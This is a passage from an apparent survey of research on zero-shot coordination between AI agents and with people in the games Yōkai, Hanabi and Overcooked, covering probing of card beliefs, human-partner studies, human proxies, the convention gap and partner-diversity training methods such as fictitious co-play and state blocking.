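Relabelling the colors, as Hu and colleagues did in Hanabi, achieved little in Yōkai. Agents can still agree to gather the first color they find in the top left corner, while a partner from another run may expect it in the bottom right. Rotating the board prevents this. The list of symmetries leaves out mirror images, which also keep neighboring cards together, so some conventions about position may have survived.

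Agents fail at the harder versions of Yōkai even with familiar partners, so these versions don't yet test coordination. In the 16-card game, ordinary self-play scored 0.0. In the nine-card game without the memory aid, other-play also scored 0.0, and a network with a larger memory raised this only to 0.3.

### Reading card beliefs from the network

Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that the rate of successful early endings reflects theory of mind, since players who stop early have to rely on what they infer from each other. But a private code can work equally well with a familiar partner, and ordinary self-play agents won early in 89% of games. The researchers examined the agents' networks to see what the agents had worked out about the cards.

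They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each agent, they trained one probe per board position to predict the color of the card there, using 80% of the agent's self-play games. They tested the probes on the remaining self-play games and on games with unfamiliar partners (cross-play). The probes did better than chance in self-play, but their accuracy fell in cross-play for every method.

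Ruhdorfer and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents fail to maintain consistent beliefs with new partners. That may be right, since an agent that misreads its partner's moves will be wrong about the cards. But the probes were trained only on self-play. An unfamiliar partner creates unusual positions, where the network may represent the same information in a form that the probes can't decode. Training new probes on cross-play games would help distinguish these explanations.

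The cards an agent has never looked at are the most relevant to theory of mind, because it can learn about them only from the other cards or from its partner's behavior. For these cards, the probes did better than chance only with other-play and off-belief agents, whose training methods directly restrict private codes. Ordinary and high-entropy agents scored higher in self-play, but the probes found no sign that they made these inferences. They may still store the information in a more complicated form. The probes tested only for beliefs about cards, not for whether an agent represents what its partner knows, which Alice would need to do to tell that Bob had understood her move.

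## Hanabi agents with human partners

Agents that coordinate well with each other in Hanabi may still be poor partners for people. Hu and colleagues tested two learned agents with 20 board game players and compared only the scores. Later researchers asked people what they thought of their partners, built agents to stand in for human players, and measured how much players inferred from a hint.

### What people think of their partners

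For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues recruited 29 adults to play with two bots, the hand-written SmartBot and the other-play agent with the auxiliary task, which had the best cross-play score of its time. After a practice game, each person played three games with one bot and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" after each game and compared the bots at the end.

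Scores with other-play and SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), although the researchers had expected people to do better with other-play and to prefer it. People preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which bot they trusted, which they understood and which was the better player. Opinions were split on the eighth, which asked about mental workload. One participant scored 70 points over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

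Most of the dislike of other-play came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 judged it much more harshly than the other ten, while the two groups gave SmartBot about the same ratings. After other-play failed to act on several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people found other-play undemanding only because they had given up on working with it.

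Siu and colleagues point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterward what went wrong, unlike the partners that other-play prepares agents for. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory that successful teammates need shared knowledge, the ability to anticipate each other, and the ability to redirect each other. A bot that ignores hints makes all three difficult, even if the team scores decently.

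With only 29 people and widely varying scores, the study can't show that the two bots were equally good. It also tested only one learned agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 241 people and eight bots, including off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4. Each person played four games, including one practice game, with each of two bots and earned more money for higher scores.

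The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings, so people don't object to partners just because they are learned. Other-play was again rated poorly, but this time SmartBot's ratings were comparable, so the strong preference for SmartBot found in 2021 didn't clearly reappear. The difference may come from the participants' experience. Most of the 2021 participants were experienced players, whereas only 93 of the 241 in this study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

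The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the bot was again weak, at 0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random. Inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs bots built by different methods, was even less informative. Other-play had the highest average on this test, 16.4 compared with 13.5 for level 4 off-belief agents, yet people scored lower with it and liked it less. Cross-play results depend on which bots are in the pool, and these bots evidently didn't resemble people very closely.

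Participants could also press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the bot had played a card that the available information showed to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to people. That seems sensible, but such moves may not explain the ratings. In games with other bots, other-play made this mistake on 1.2% of its turns and level 4 agents on 1.0%. With so few bots, any other difference between them could explain the ratings.

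### Building stand-ins for human players

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players.

Players on this site learn a shared system, the H-Group conventions, which includes rules for telling which card a hint is mainly about, warning a partner to save a card, and using the finesse. Players learn different parts of the system and combine them as their skill allows, so their games vary. Still, the proxies represent one community of trained players, and people who learned Hanabi casually at home might play quite differently.

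The first step was behavioural cloning, using a network with a memory. Such clones are fragile because a small mistake can lead to a position absent from the recorded games, where the clone has nothing to copy. In self-play, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, while the three-player clones, which had less data, scored zero in 76% and 66%.

Dizdarević and colleagues then improved each clone by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimized

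L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D

D = Σ π_clone(a) log[ π_clone(a) / π_proxy(a) ]

where L_RL is the usual loss for raising the score, and the sum runs over the available actions a. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the proxy gives every action the same probability as the clone does. It becomes large when the proxy rarely chooses something the clone often does. The weight λ sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to the clone. When the researchers left out the penalty, the resulting agents were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

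The penalty let the agents learn to recover from mistakes without inventing a new code. The two proxies for two-player games averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play, and those for three-player games averaged 20.88 and 21.21. None scored zero in more than 0.34% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies usually coordinated very well with the original clones but sometimes failed completely. On human games left out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time. The clones' first choice matched 3 and 8 percentage points more often. The person's move was among the two-player proxies' top two choices 82% of the time and their top four 95% of the time. The three-player proxies' first choice matched 43% and 44% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had similar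 knowledge of the cards they played.

These are good checks of how the proxies play with partners who know the same conventions, but weaker checks of how they respond when a partner does something strange. The proxies have a memory of the game so far, and Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to take account of a partner's unexpected moves, but their training did not teach them how a person would do so. Siu and colleagues note that agents trained on human games probably miss how people change their effort or strategy after losing trust in a partner, as the participants who gave up on other-play did. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the real test of the proxies would be games with people.

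### The first leaderboards

To enter the challenge, a researcher registers an agent, which plays 1,000 games with the proxies through an online service. The proxies can't be downloaded, so nobody can train an agent with them. Entrants may use 3,079 of the human games, a small sample chosen to encourage methods that need little human data.

The table shows the scores that Dizdarević and colleagues published with the challenge. Their best-response agent trained with a model that had learned to imitate the players in the public games. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to respond best to many self-play agents, including versions saved partway through their training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received a text description of the position and had no special training in Hanabi.

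| Agent | 2 players: mean | 2 players: median | 3 players: mean | 3 players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
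| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone of the public games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning won the two-player contest without using any human games. It has no three-player score because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player agents. Its win is consistent with the ratings people gave it in the 2025 study. Many of the H-Group conventions build on pointing out useful cards, which higher-level off-belief agents also expect their partners to do. These first entries did not include Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents, which did better than off-belief learning in cross-play.

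Other-play's mean of 13.91 is well below its median of 19, as happens when an agent usually does well but sometimes loses all its lives. DeepSeek-R1 led the three-player contest, but its results come from only 100 games.

The small public sample seems to have held back the methods that learn from people. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response to a clone of the full two-player dataset, it averaged 22.59 with the proxies, nearly as much as the proxies averaged with each other. The test somewhat favors this agent, though, because the clone it trained with and the proxies it was tested with were built from the same games.

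In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict moves in human games they haven't seen. The score is a loss, so lower is better. In the two-player version, plain clones did best at 0.86, off-belief learning scored 1.33, and the best response to a clone scored 10.82, far worse than treating all 20 possible moves as equally likely. Yet the best response was the second-best partner. Its predictions appear to come from its own policy, in which case the test measures whether the agent would have made the person's move. An agent can know what its partner is likely to do and still choose a different move on its own turn.

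### The convention gap

Scores with people or proxies don't reveal how much a player reads into a hint. *The Convention Gap* proposes a way to measure this from the record of a game. For every card played, a program calculates the probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Then

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

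In the paper's example, hints have told Bob that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Bob can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 among the discards and his partner's cards. The remaining copies are as follows.

| Card | Copies Bob can't see | Playable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
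| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Hints haven't restricted the other cards in Bob's hand, so all eight copies are equally likely. Five of the eight would fail if played, so the predicted failure rate is 62.5%. If players made many plays like this one and only 20% failed, the gap would be 42.5 percentage points.

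The human pairs in the study came from hanab.live. The games between people and AI partners came from an earlier experiment with three hand-written bots. For those games, the table counts only the people's plays. The AI pairs were seven hand-written programs in simulated games, and the off-belief agents played with copies of themselves.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
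|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Hand-written AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

People made plays that looked risky but usually succeeded. The hand-written AI pairs mostly avoided risk. In 82% of their plays the card was certain to succeed, so the gap between expected and actual success was zero regardless of what the partner meant by its hints. Their result therefore applies to these cautious programs and not to AI agents in general, as the off-belief rows show.

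When people played with AI partners, the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates of their plays depended heavily on the bot. Two bots, Full and Intentional, chose hints based on the action each hint was meant to prompt. The third, Outer, gave hints that added information but did not take into account how the person would respond. People's plays had a predicted failure rate of 38% to 41% with all three bots, but they failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer, so the gap was only 6.2 points with Outer. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

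People apparently read intentions into Outer's hints that weren't there, or at least didn't become much more careful when the hints proved less useful. They had little time to learn, since half the participants played at most two games. Two enthusiasts made 53% of the plays, but weighting participants equally lowers the overall gap only to 14.6 points.

### Why a gap doesn't prove a convention

*The Convention Gap* proves that the gap averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices carry no information about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold and the average isn't zero, the partner's choices must have carried extra information, but this doesn't establish that the two players shared a convention.

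Suppose that Alice is three times as likely to have given her last hint if Bob's card in the example is playable as when it isn't, an invented figure. The five losing copies then have a weight of 1 each and the three playable copies a weight of 3 each, so the probability of failure falls to 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%. If Bob plays the card every time, the gap is about 27 points, close to the figure for human pairs. But Bob may simply play whatever card Alice last pointed at, without having agreed on anything with her or considered what she was thinking.

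The paper's simulations included a similar pair of programs, in which one favored hints about playable cards and the other played the card it had a hint about. The gap reached 15.5 points. Conventions are arbitrary, so whether this behavior counts as a convention depends partly on how natural it is to point at a card that someone should play.

There is better evidence that people were using what the hints implied. When people in human pairs played a card, it failed 5.3% of the time. On the same turns, the card that was safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time. People were therefore using more than the literal facts to choose cards. Either a fixed rule or reasoning about the partner could explain this, and the website's records can't rule out outside help such as chat.

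A larger gap also does not mean better play. The human pairs had a larger gap than the Level 5 agents but averaged 18.5 points, compared with about 24 for the agents. A player who waits for enough hints to be sure of every card has no gap.

### Hints that point to another card

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) broke the human and off-belief gaps down by situation. The two were similar in many common situations. When a player received a color hint about a card and immediately played it, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5 agents. This response, which amounts to a rule that a color hint marks a card as playable, accounted for about three quarters of the level 5 gap.

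People and level 5 agents differed mainly in how they responded to hints about a different card. After a color hint, people sometimes played a card that the hint hadn't pointed to, and the gap on these plays was 61.3 points. For level 5 agents, the gap was 13.7 points, and they made such plays about a tenth as often. In the 193 clearest cases, no hint had ever touched the card the person played. A literal reading predicted that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but only 5.7% did.

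This pattern matches the finesse. In the earlier example with Alice, Bob and Carol, the hint went to a third player, but the convention has two-player forms in which the partner plays a card from an agreed position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal found the same difference in the challenge's 1,858 public two-player games, which don't overlap with their first set. But these games come from the same community, so they can't show that players outside it use indirect hints.

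Off-belief learning may be unable to discover the finesse because each level builds on the one before. A level 1 Alice hints about a card to convey facts about that card. A level 2 Bob interprets her hint that way, so he has little reason to play a different card, and an Alice at the next level has little reason to expect him to. The finesse works only if both players adopt it together. Fukushima and Puphal suggest an explanation along these lines but haven't tested it. Adding levels didn't seem to help, since no level came near the human gap in these situations.

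People on hanab.live didn't have to discover the finesse with each partner either. The gap was still 22.1 points for pairs who appeared only once in the records and whose members had played at most two of the recorded games, so these players seem to have learned the conventions beforehand.

The finding also raises the question of whether human proxies learn rare conventions, since these give a clone few examples to learn from. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public games. It learned the common response to color hints, with a gap of 59.9 points when the hinted card was the newest, but the gap was −5.7 points after color hints about a different card, with a margin of error that includes zero.

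The clone was too weak to play with itself, so Fukushima and Puphal tested it with a level 5 agent that almost never gives indirect hints. This is a problem because a person who treated that agent's hints as finesses might have failed too. The challenge's own proxies learned from far more games and then had further training, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure whether these proxies understand the finesse. If they don't, an agent could do well on the leaderboard and still confuse the people the proxies represent.

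### Blocking conventions

We can't tell from a large gap in some situation how much the team depends on it, so Fukushima and Puphal interfered with level 5 agents during play. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, they blocked the play and the agent took its next-best move. They compared results on the same 1,000 decks with and without the block. Because any interference disrupts a game, they also blocked plays at random about as often.

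Blocking the situation that contributed most to the gap lowered the average score by 0.39 points. Random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, so little of the loss was due to the convention itself. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked each of the top eight situations separately, the losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84.

The agents could use the same information in other ways. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked only the immediate response to a color hint, agents often played the card on a later turn instead, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When they prevented the agents from ever playing a card known only by its color, the score fell by 5.77 points. Blocking several situations together removes more of these alternatives, which would explain why the score then falls by more than the sum of the separate drops.

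Some of the extra loss may just reflect heavier disruption, because the experiment included no random blocks as frequent as the joint ones. The agents also had no chance to retrain, and might have found new workarounds if they had. The experiment couldn't measure the value of the finesse, since the agents used it too rarely for blocking it to make any difference.

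## Overcooked with varied partners and human data

In the cooking game Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, unlike in Hanabi, where players have to interpret signals about hidden cards. The difficulty is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. Researchers have used Overcooked mainly to study how agents can learn to work with people.

### A collision in the ring

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a grid, and at each step each cook moves one square, stays put, or uses whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

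One of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow corridor around a central counter. The onions are near the bottom left corner and the two pots are near the top right. A cook can carry an onion clockwise, up the left side and along the top, or counterclockwise, along the bottom and up the right side. Either direction works if both cooks use it, and agents that train together settle on one.

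If a clockwise agent is then paired with a counterclockwise one, they meet head-on and block each other. Neither has practiced being blocked there, so both may keep trying to walk forward while the pots stay empty. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep colliding with human partners until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

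### Training with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues expected agents that had trained with a model of a person to work better with people. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, divided the recordings in two, and used behavioural cloning to make a model from each half. One clone served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy in tests, so agents trained with the first clone were tested with one they had not trained with. The clones sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

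An agent then learned a best response to the first clone. In most kitchens, the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

Self-play agents scored very well with each other, but when paired with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. The best response scored higher with the proxy, though not as high as an agent trained with it.

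The researchers also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the best response outscored two kinds of self-play agent, one trained with copies of itself and the other trained in a population of three. In the other two kitchens, it roughly matched the better self-play agent.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In a kitchen called Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, and people learned to keep it clear. The researchers excluded 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

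### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the cloned human with a large set of artificial partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, using different random seeds. In Coordination Ring, some may learn to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that reached half the final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
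3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with one of them, drawn at random, in each game. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to fit in with them.

Including early versions of the training partners mattered most. Agents trained with both early and finished versions delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 for agents trained with finished partners alone. Varying the partners' network designs raised the average from 4.7 to 7.0, but didn't help when early versions were included. The early versions probably helped because people stand still much more than finished agents do, and unskilled partners give an agent practice with someone who is slow or in the way. Increasing the number of self-play partners from four to 32 raised the average from 8.4 soups to 10.6, but using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

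In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games and earned ten cents per soup. They delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a behavioral clone of human play. After every two games, they compared their last two partners. They preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each alternative, but the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one, although their scores with the two were similar.

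The study doesn't show that human data is unnecessary, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll's team, and divided them between two clones. Training with varied partners may also be less useful when players have to interpret each other's signals. In two-player Hanabi, fictitious co-play did much worse than off-belief learning when paired with human proxies.

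### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent, so it exposes its partner to more situations, and this variety might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because of an experiment with a planning program in two kitchens. The program worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step and replanned, so its play did not depend on having encountered a situation before. It still scored far lower with the proxy than with itself. Much of the loss seemed to arise because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible.

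*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfamiliar situations are most of the problem for trained agents. It uses a small game to show how a failure in an unfamiliar situation can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, and the game lights the even-numbered one for a cat and the odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees the lit bulb and names the animal.

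Bob can respond correctly whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on a convention. Yet self-play agents from separate training runs failed when paired with each other, because each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play but changed where their practice games began. Ten times during training, they had every pair of agents play together, saved every tenth position, and started later practice games from those positions. Each agent still practiced only with itself, so no two agents could work out a convention together. The table shows average scores with and without the extra starting positions.

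| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, extra positions | Cross-play, extra positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the kitchens never had a gap between self-play and cross-play. In Forced Coordination, where one cook has to pass onions and plates to the other, the gap almost disappeared. The agents there evidently had compatible strategies but struggled when a partner carried them out a little differently. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens aren't suitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

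The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where the gap fell only from 118 to 71. Conventions about direction could account for some of the remaining gap, as could differences in skill, since only some of the agents found a faster strategy. All ten agents also drew on the same saved positions, which may have made them more alike in their habits as well as more robust. These positions came from games with the partners the agents would later be tested with, so the method can diagnose failures, but designers who don't share agents couldn't use it for training.

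The planning experiment is consistent with this conclusion. It shows that a wrong expectation about a slow, human-like partner can hurt performance by itself, while Gessler and colleagues tested trained agents with each other.

### Hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where one cook knows the recipe and the other has to find it out. The recipe changes during the game, and a display shows it only to a cook standing nearby. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing between two equally likely recipes averages zero points.

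The kitchens differ in how the uninformed cook can learn the recipe. In the first type, the informed cook can take a penalty to press a button that reveals it, much as Alice could take a penalty to remove the barrier in the cat and dog game. In the second type there is no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Suppose Alice puts an onion on the counter when the recipe calls for broccoli. Bob has never played with her, so he makes onion soup and loses points. When she gives the same signal again, he can infer that she means broccoli. An agent that always interprets an onion the same way will fail with half of its partners. In the third type, the cooks get no such feedback, and the uninformed cook has to watch which ingredients the other puts in the pot.

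The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each type.

| Training method | Button: self-play | Button: cross-play | Feedback: self-play | Feedback: cross-play | Watching: self-play | Watching: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 | 172 | 36 |
| Extra starting positions | 156 | −17 | 161 | −55 | 170 | 112 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 | 121 | −3 | 149 | 47 |
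| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 | 22 | 1 |

Extra starting positions helped a lot in the kitchen where cooks learn by watching. An ingredient in the pot already suggests the recipe, so an agent mostly needs practice at responding to it. In the other two kitchens, cross-play scores stayed below zero, as one would expect if the agents had incompatible codes. Self-play agents did signal by placing ingredients on the counter, and a new partner often delivered the wrong dish repeatedly.

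No method did well in the kitchen with feedback, the one that most clearly requires learning about a partner during the game. Fictitious co-play scored poorly even in self-play, perhaps because Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might need more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, scatters onions, plates, pots and serving areas around them, and checks that the cooks can still make soup. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. An agent trains by ordinary self-play in a stream of these new kitchens and never sees the five originals during training.

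An agent trained in a single kitchen can memorize a sequence such as walking to the third square and picking up what is there. Because that sequence is useless in a different kitchen, agents trained across many kitchens have to learn what onions and pots are for and how to get around another cook wherever they meet. In cross-play, these agents scored higher in the original kitchens than fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. The fictitious co-play agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

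Jha's team also tested their agents with 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit, a larger ring where cooks can pass onions over the middle counter. Teams scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with fictitious co-play, but lower than with E3T, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023. E3T makes the training partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. The E3T agent had also trained in the kitchens used for the test.

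People nevertheless gave the cross-environment agent better ratings than E3T and collided with it less. Jha and colleagues think it learned a general norm of getting out of the way, which people like even when the team delivers fewer soups. The agent may also have lost points by going along with people's inefficient strategies.

When Jha and colleagues first added varied partners to varied kitchens, by combining their method with E3T's noisy partners, the cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suggest that so much variation needs larger networks and longer training.

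### State blocking

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the partners without changing the kitchen. They choose a state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular place, and penalize a training partner for coming close to it. The partner's reward at each step becomes

R̃ = R − α / (d + ε)

where R is the normal reward, d measures how far the new state is from the blocked one, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A partner that would normally go clockwise may go the other way to avoid a blocked corner. Since it still earns points for soup, it learns a different but sensible strategy, whereas a partner with added random moves mostly just makes mistakes.

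The main agent practices half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners. It receives the normal reward and doesn't know which state is blocked. Some states, such as picking up a plate, are essential, and a partner that avoids them is nearly useless. The method therefore estimates how much each block would lower the score and gradually uses the most damaging blocks less often.

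The table gives cross-play scores from ten training runs per method.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Cross-environment | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking also did best in a game where four agents have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and agents from separate runs usually disagree on which to use. In cross-play, state blocking scored 957 out of a possible 1,000 or so, and the next best method scored 236.

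Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play with seven kinds of agent in all five kitchens. State blocking led to the highest scores in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per soup and the best ratings for teamwork.

The size of state blocking's lead over other methods is less certain. Kang and colleagues tuned it separately for each kitchen, and they list only five kitchens for their version of cross-environment training, far fewer than Jha's team used. Their self-play agents averaged 10 in Forced Coordination, while Gessler's averaged 138, so differences in implementation can matter as much as the choice of method.

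### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combine varied partners with varied kitchens. They first train a few agents by self-play across many kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then train a new agent with these frozen versions as partners, also across many kitchens.

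The agent has an additional task, which is to predict the next state of the game. Its network condenses what it has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. From z and the agent's own action a, it predicts the next state s′, and training maximizes

J = E[score] − λ E[−log P(s′ | z, a)]

where the second term is large when the agent gives a low probability to what actually happens, and λ sets its weight. The next state depends on what both cooks do, so a good prediction requires some idea of the partner's next move.

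The partners had trained in varied kitchens but still developed their own habits. In the same position in Coordination Ring, some started moving clockwise and others counterclockwise. In a simpler game, where two agents score by meeting at one of two goals, agents trained only with varied environments earned about half as much as the new agents when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar. These results suggest that training in many environments is not enough to produce shared norms.

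Zhang's team tested the agents with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two layouts the agents hadn't trained in. People scored higher with these agents than with cross-environment agents, fictitious co-play or three other methods, and rated them more adaptable and less frustrating. The study didn't include E3T or state blocking, so it doesn't establish which method is best with people.

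### Modelling a partner or tolerating one

An agent can be robust to many partners without modelling any of them. In Coordination Ring, it could follow the rule "if someone is in the way, turn around", which works with clockwise and counterclockwise partners without predicting what either will do. An agent that modelled its partner might notice after one lap that the partner goes clockwise, and then go clockwise itself before they could collide.

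A researcher can tell these agents apart by putting each one in the same position after games with different partners. The agent with the simple rule will do the same thing each time, because it responds only to where everyone is now. The agent with the partner model may act differently, because its actions also depend on how each partner behaved earlier.

Most Overcooked results don't include this comparison. High scores, few collisions and good ratings could all come from a tolerant rule. Carroll and colleagues saw their best-response agent follow people's choice of route when it carried onions, and Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play agents used both pots about equally, as people did. An agent could do either by reacting to its partner's current position or the contents of the pots.

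A network that predicts a partner's actions is a partner model in a broad sense, but it may not distinguish one partner from another. In state blocking, the prediction network takes only the current state as input, so it learns what a typical training partner would do in that state. Removing the network lowered the cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142, but scores varied by about 30 points between runs, so this is fairly weak evidence that the prediction helps.

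Jha and colleagues found that cross-environment agents failed to learn without a network that remembers earlier steps. These agents can see the whole kitchen, so memory could help by storing how the partner has behaved, or it might just make training easier. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier couldn't tell from such an agent's memory whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training. An agent that has practiced only with equally skilled copies of itself gains little from tracking its partner's skill.

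The same test gave a different result for one of Zhang's agents, which had trained with partners of varying skill. The classifier identified the partner's stage of training more accurately than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. In games with people, the people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

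To test for partner modelling, Zhang and colleagues then selected positions from 8,000 games that an agent had reached more than ten times with partners at each stage, and checked whether its choice of action depended on the stage. The choice depended on the stage in all five kitchens, by more than chance would explain. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more and the right pot needs two. The agent tends to use the right pot, which is closer, and leave the upper pot's last onion to its partner if the partner is skilled, but tends to complete the upper pot itself if the partner is unskilled.

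This is the best evidence in Overcooked that a robust agent uses what it has learned about its partner. It isn't conclusive, because the memory contains more than the partner's skill. For example, a team with a weak partner may reach the same position later in the game, and the agent could be responding to the time rather than the partner's skill. A stronger test would be to change only the part of the memory that represents skill and check whether the agent switches pots.

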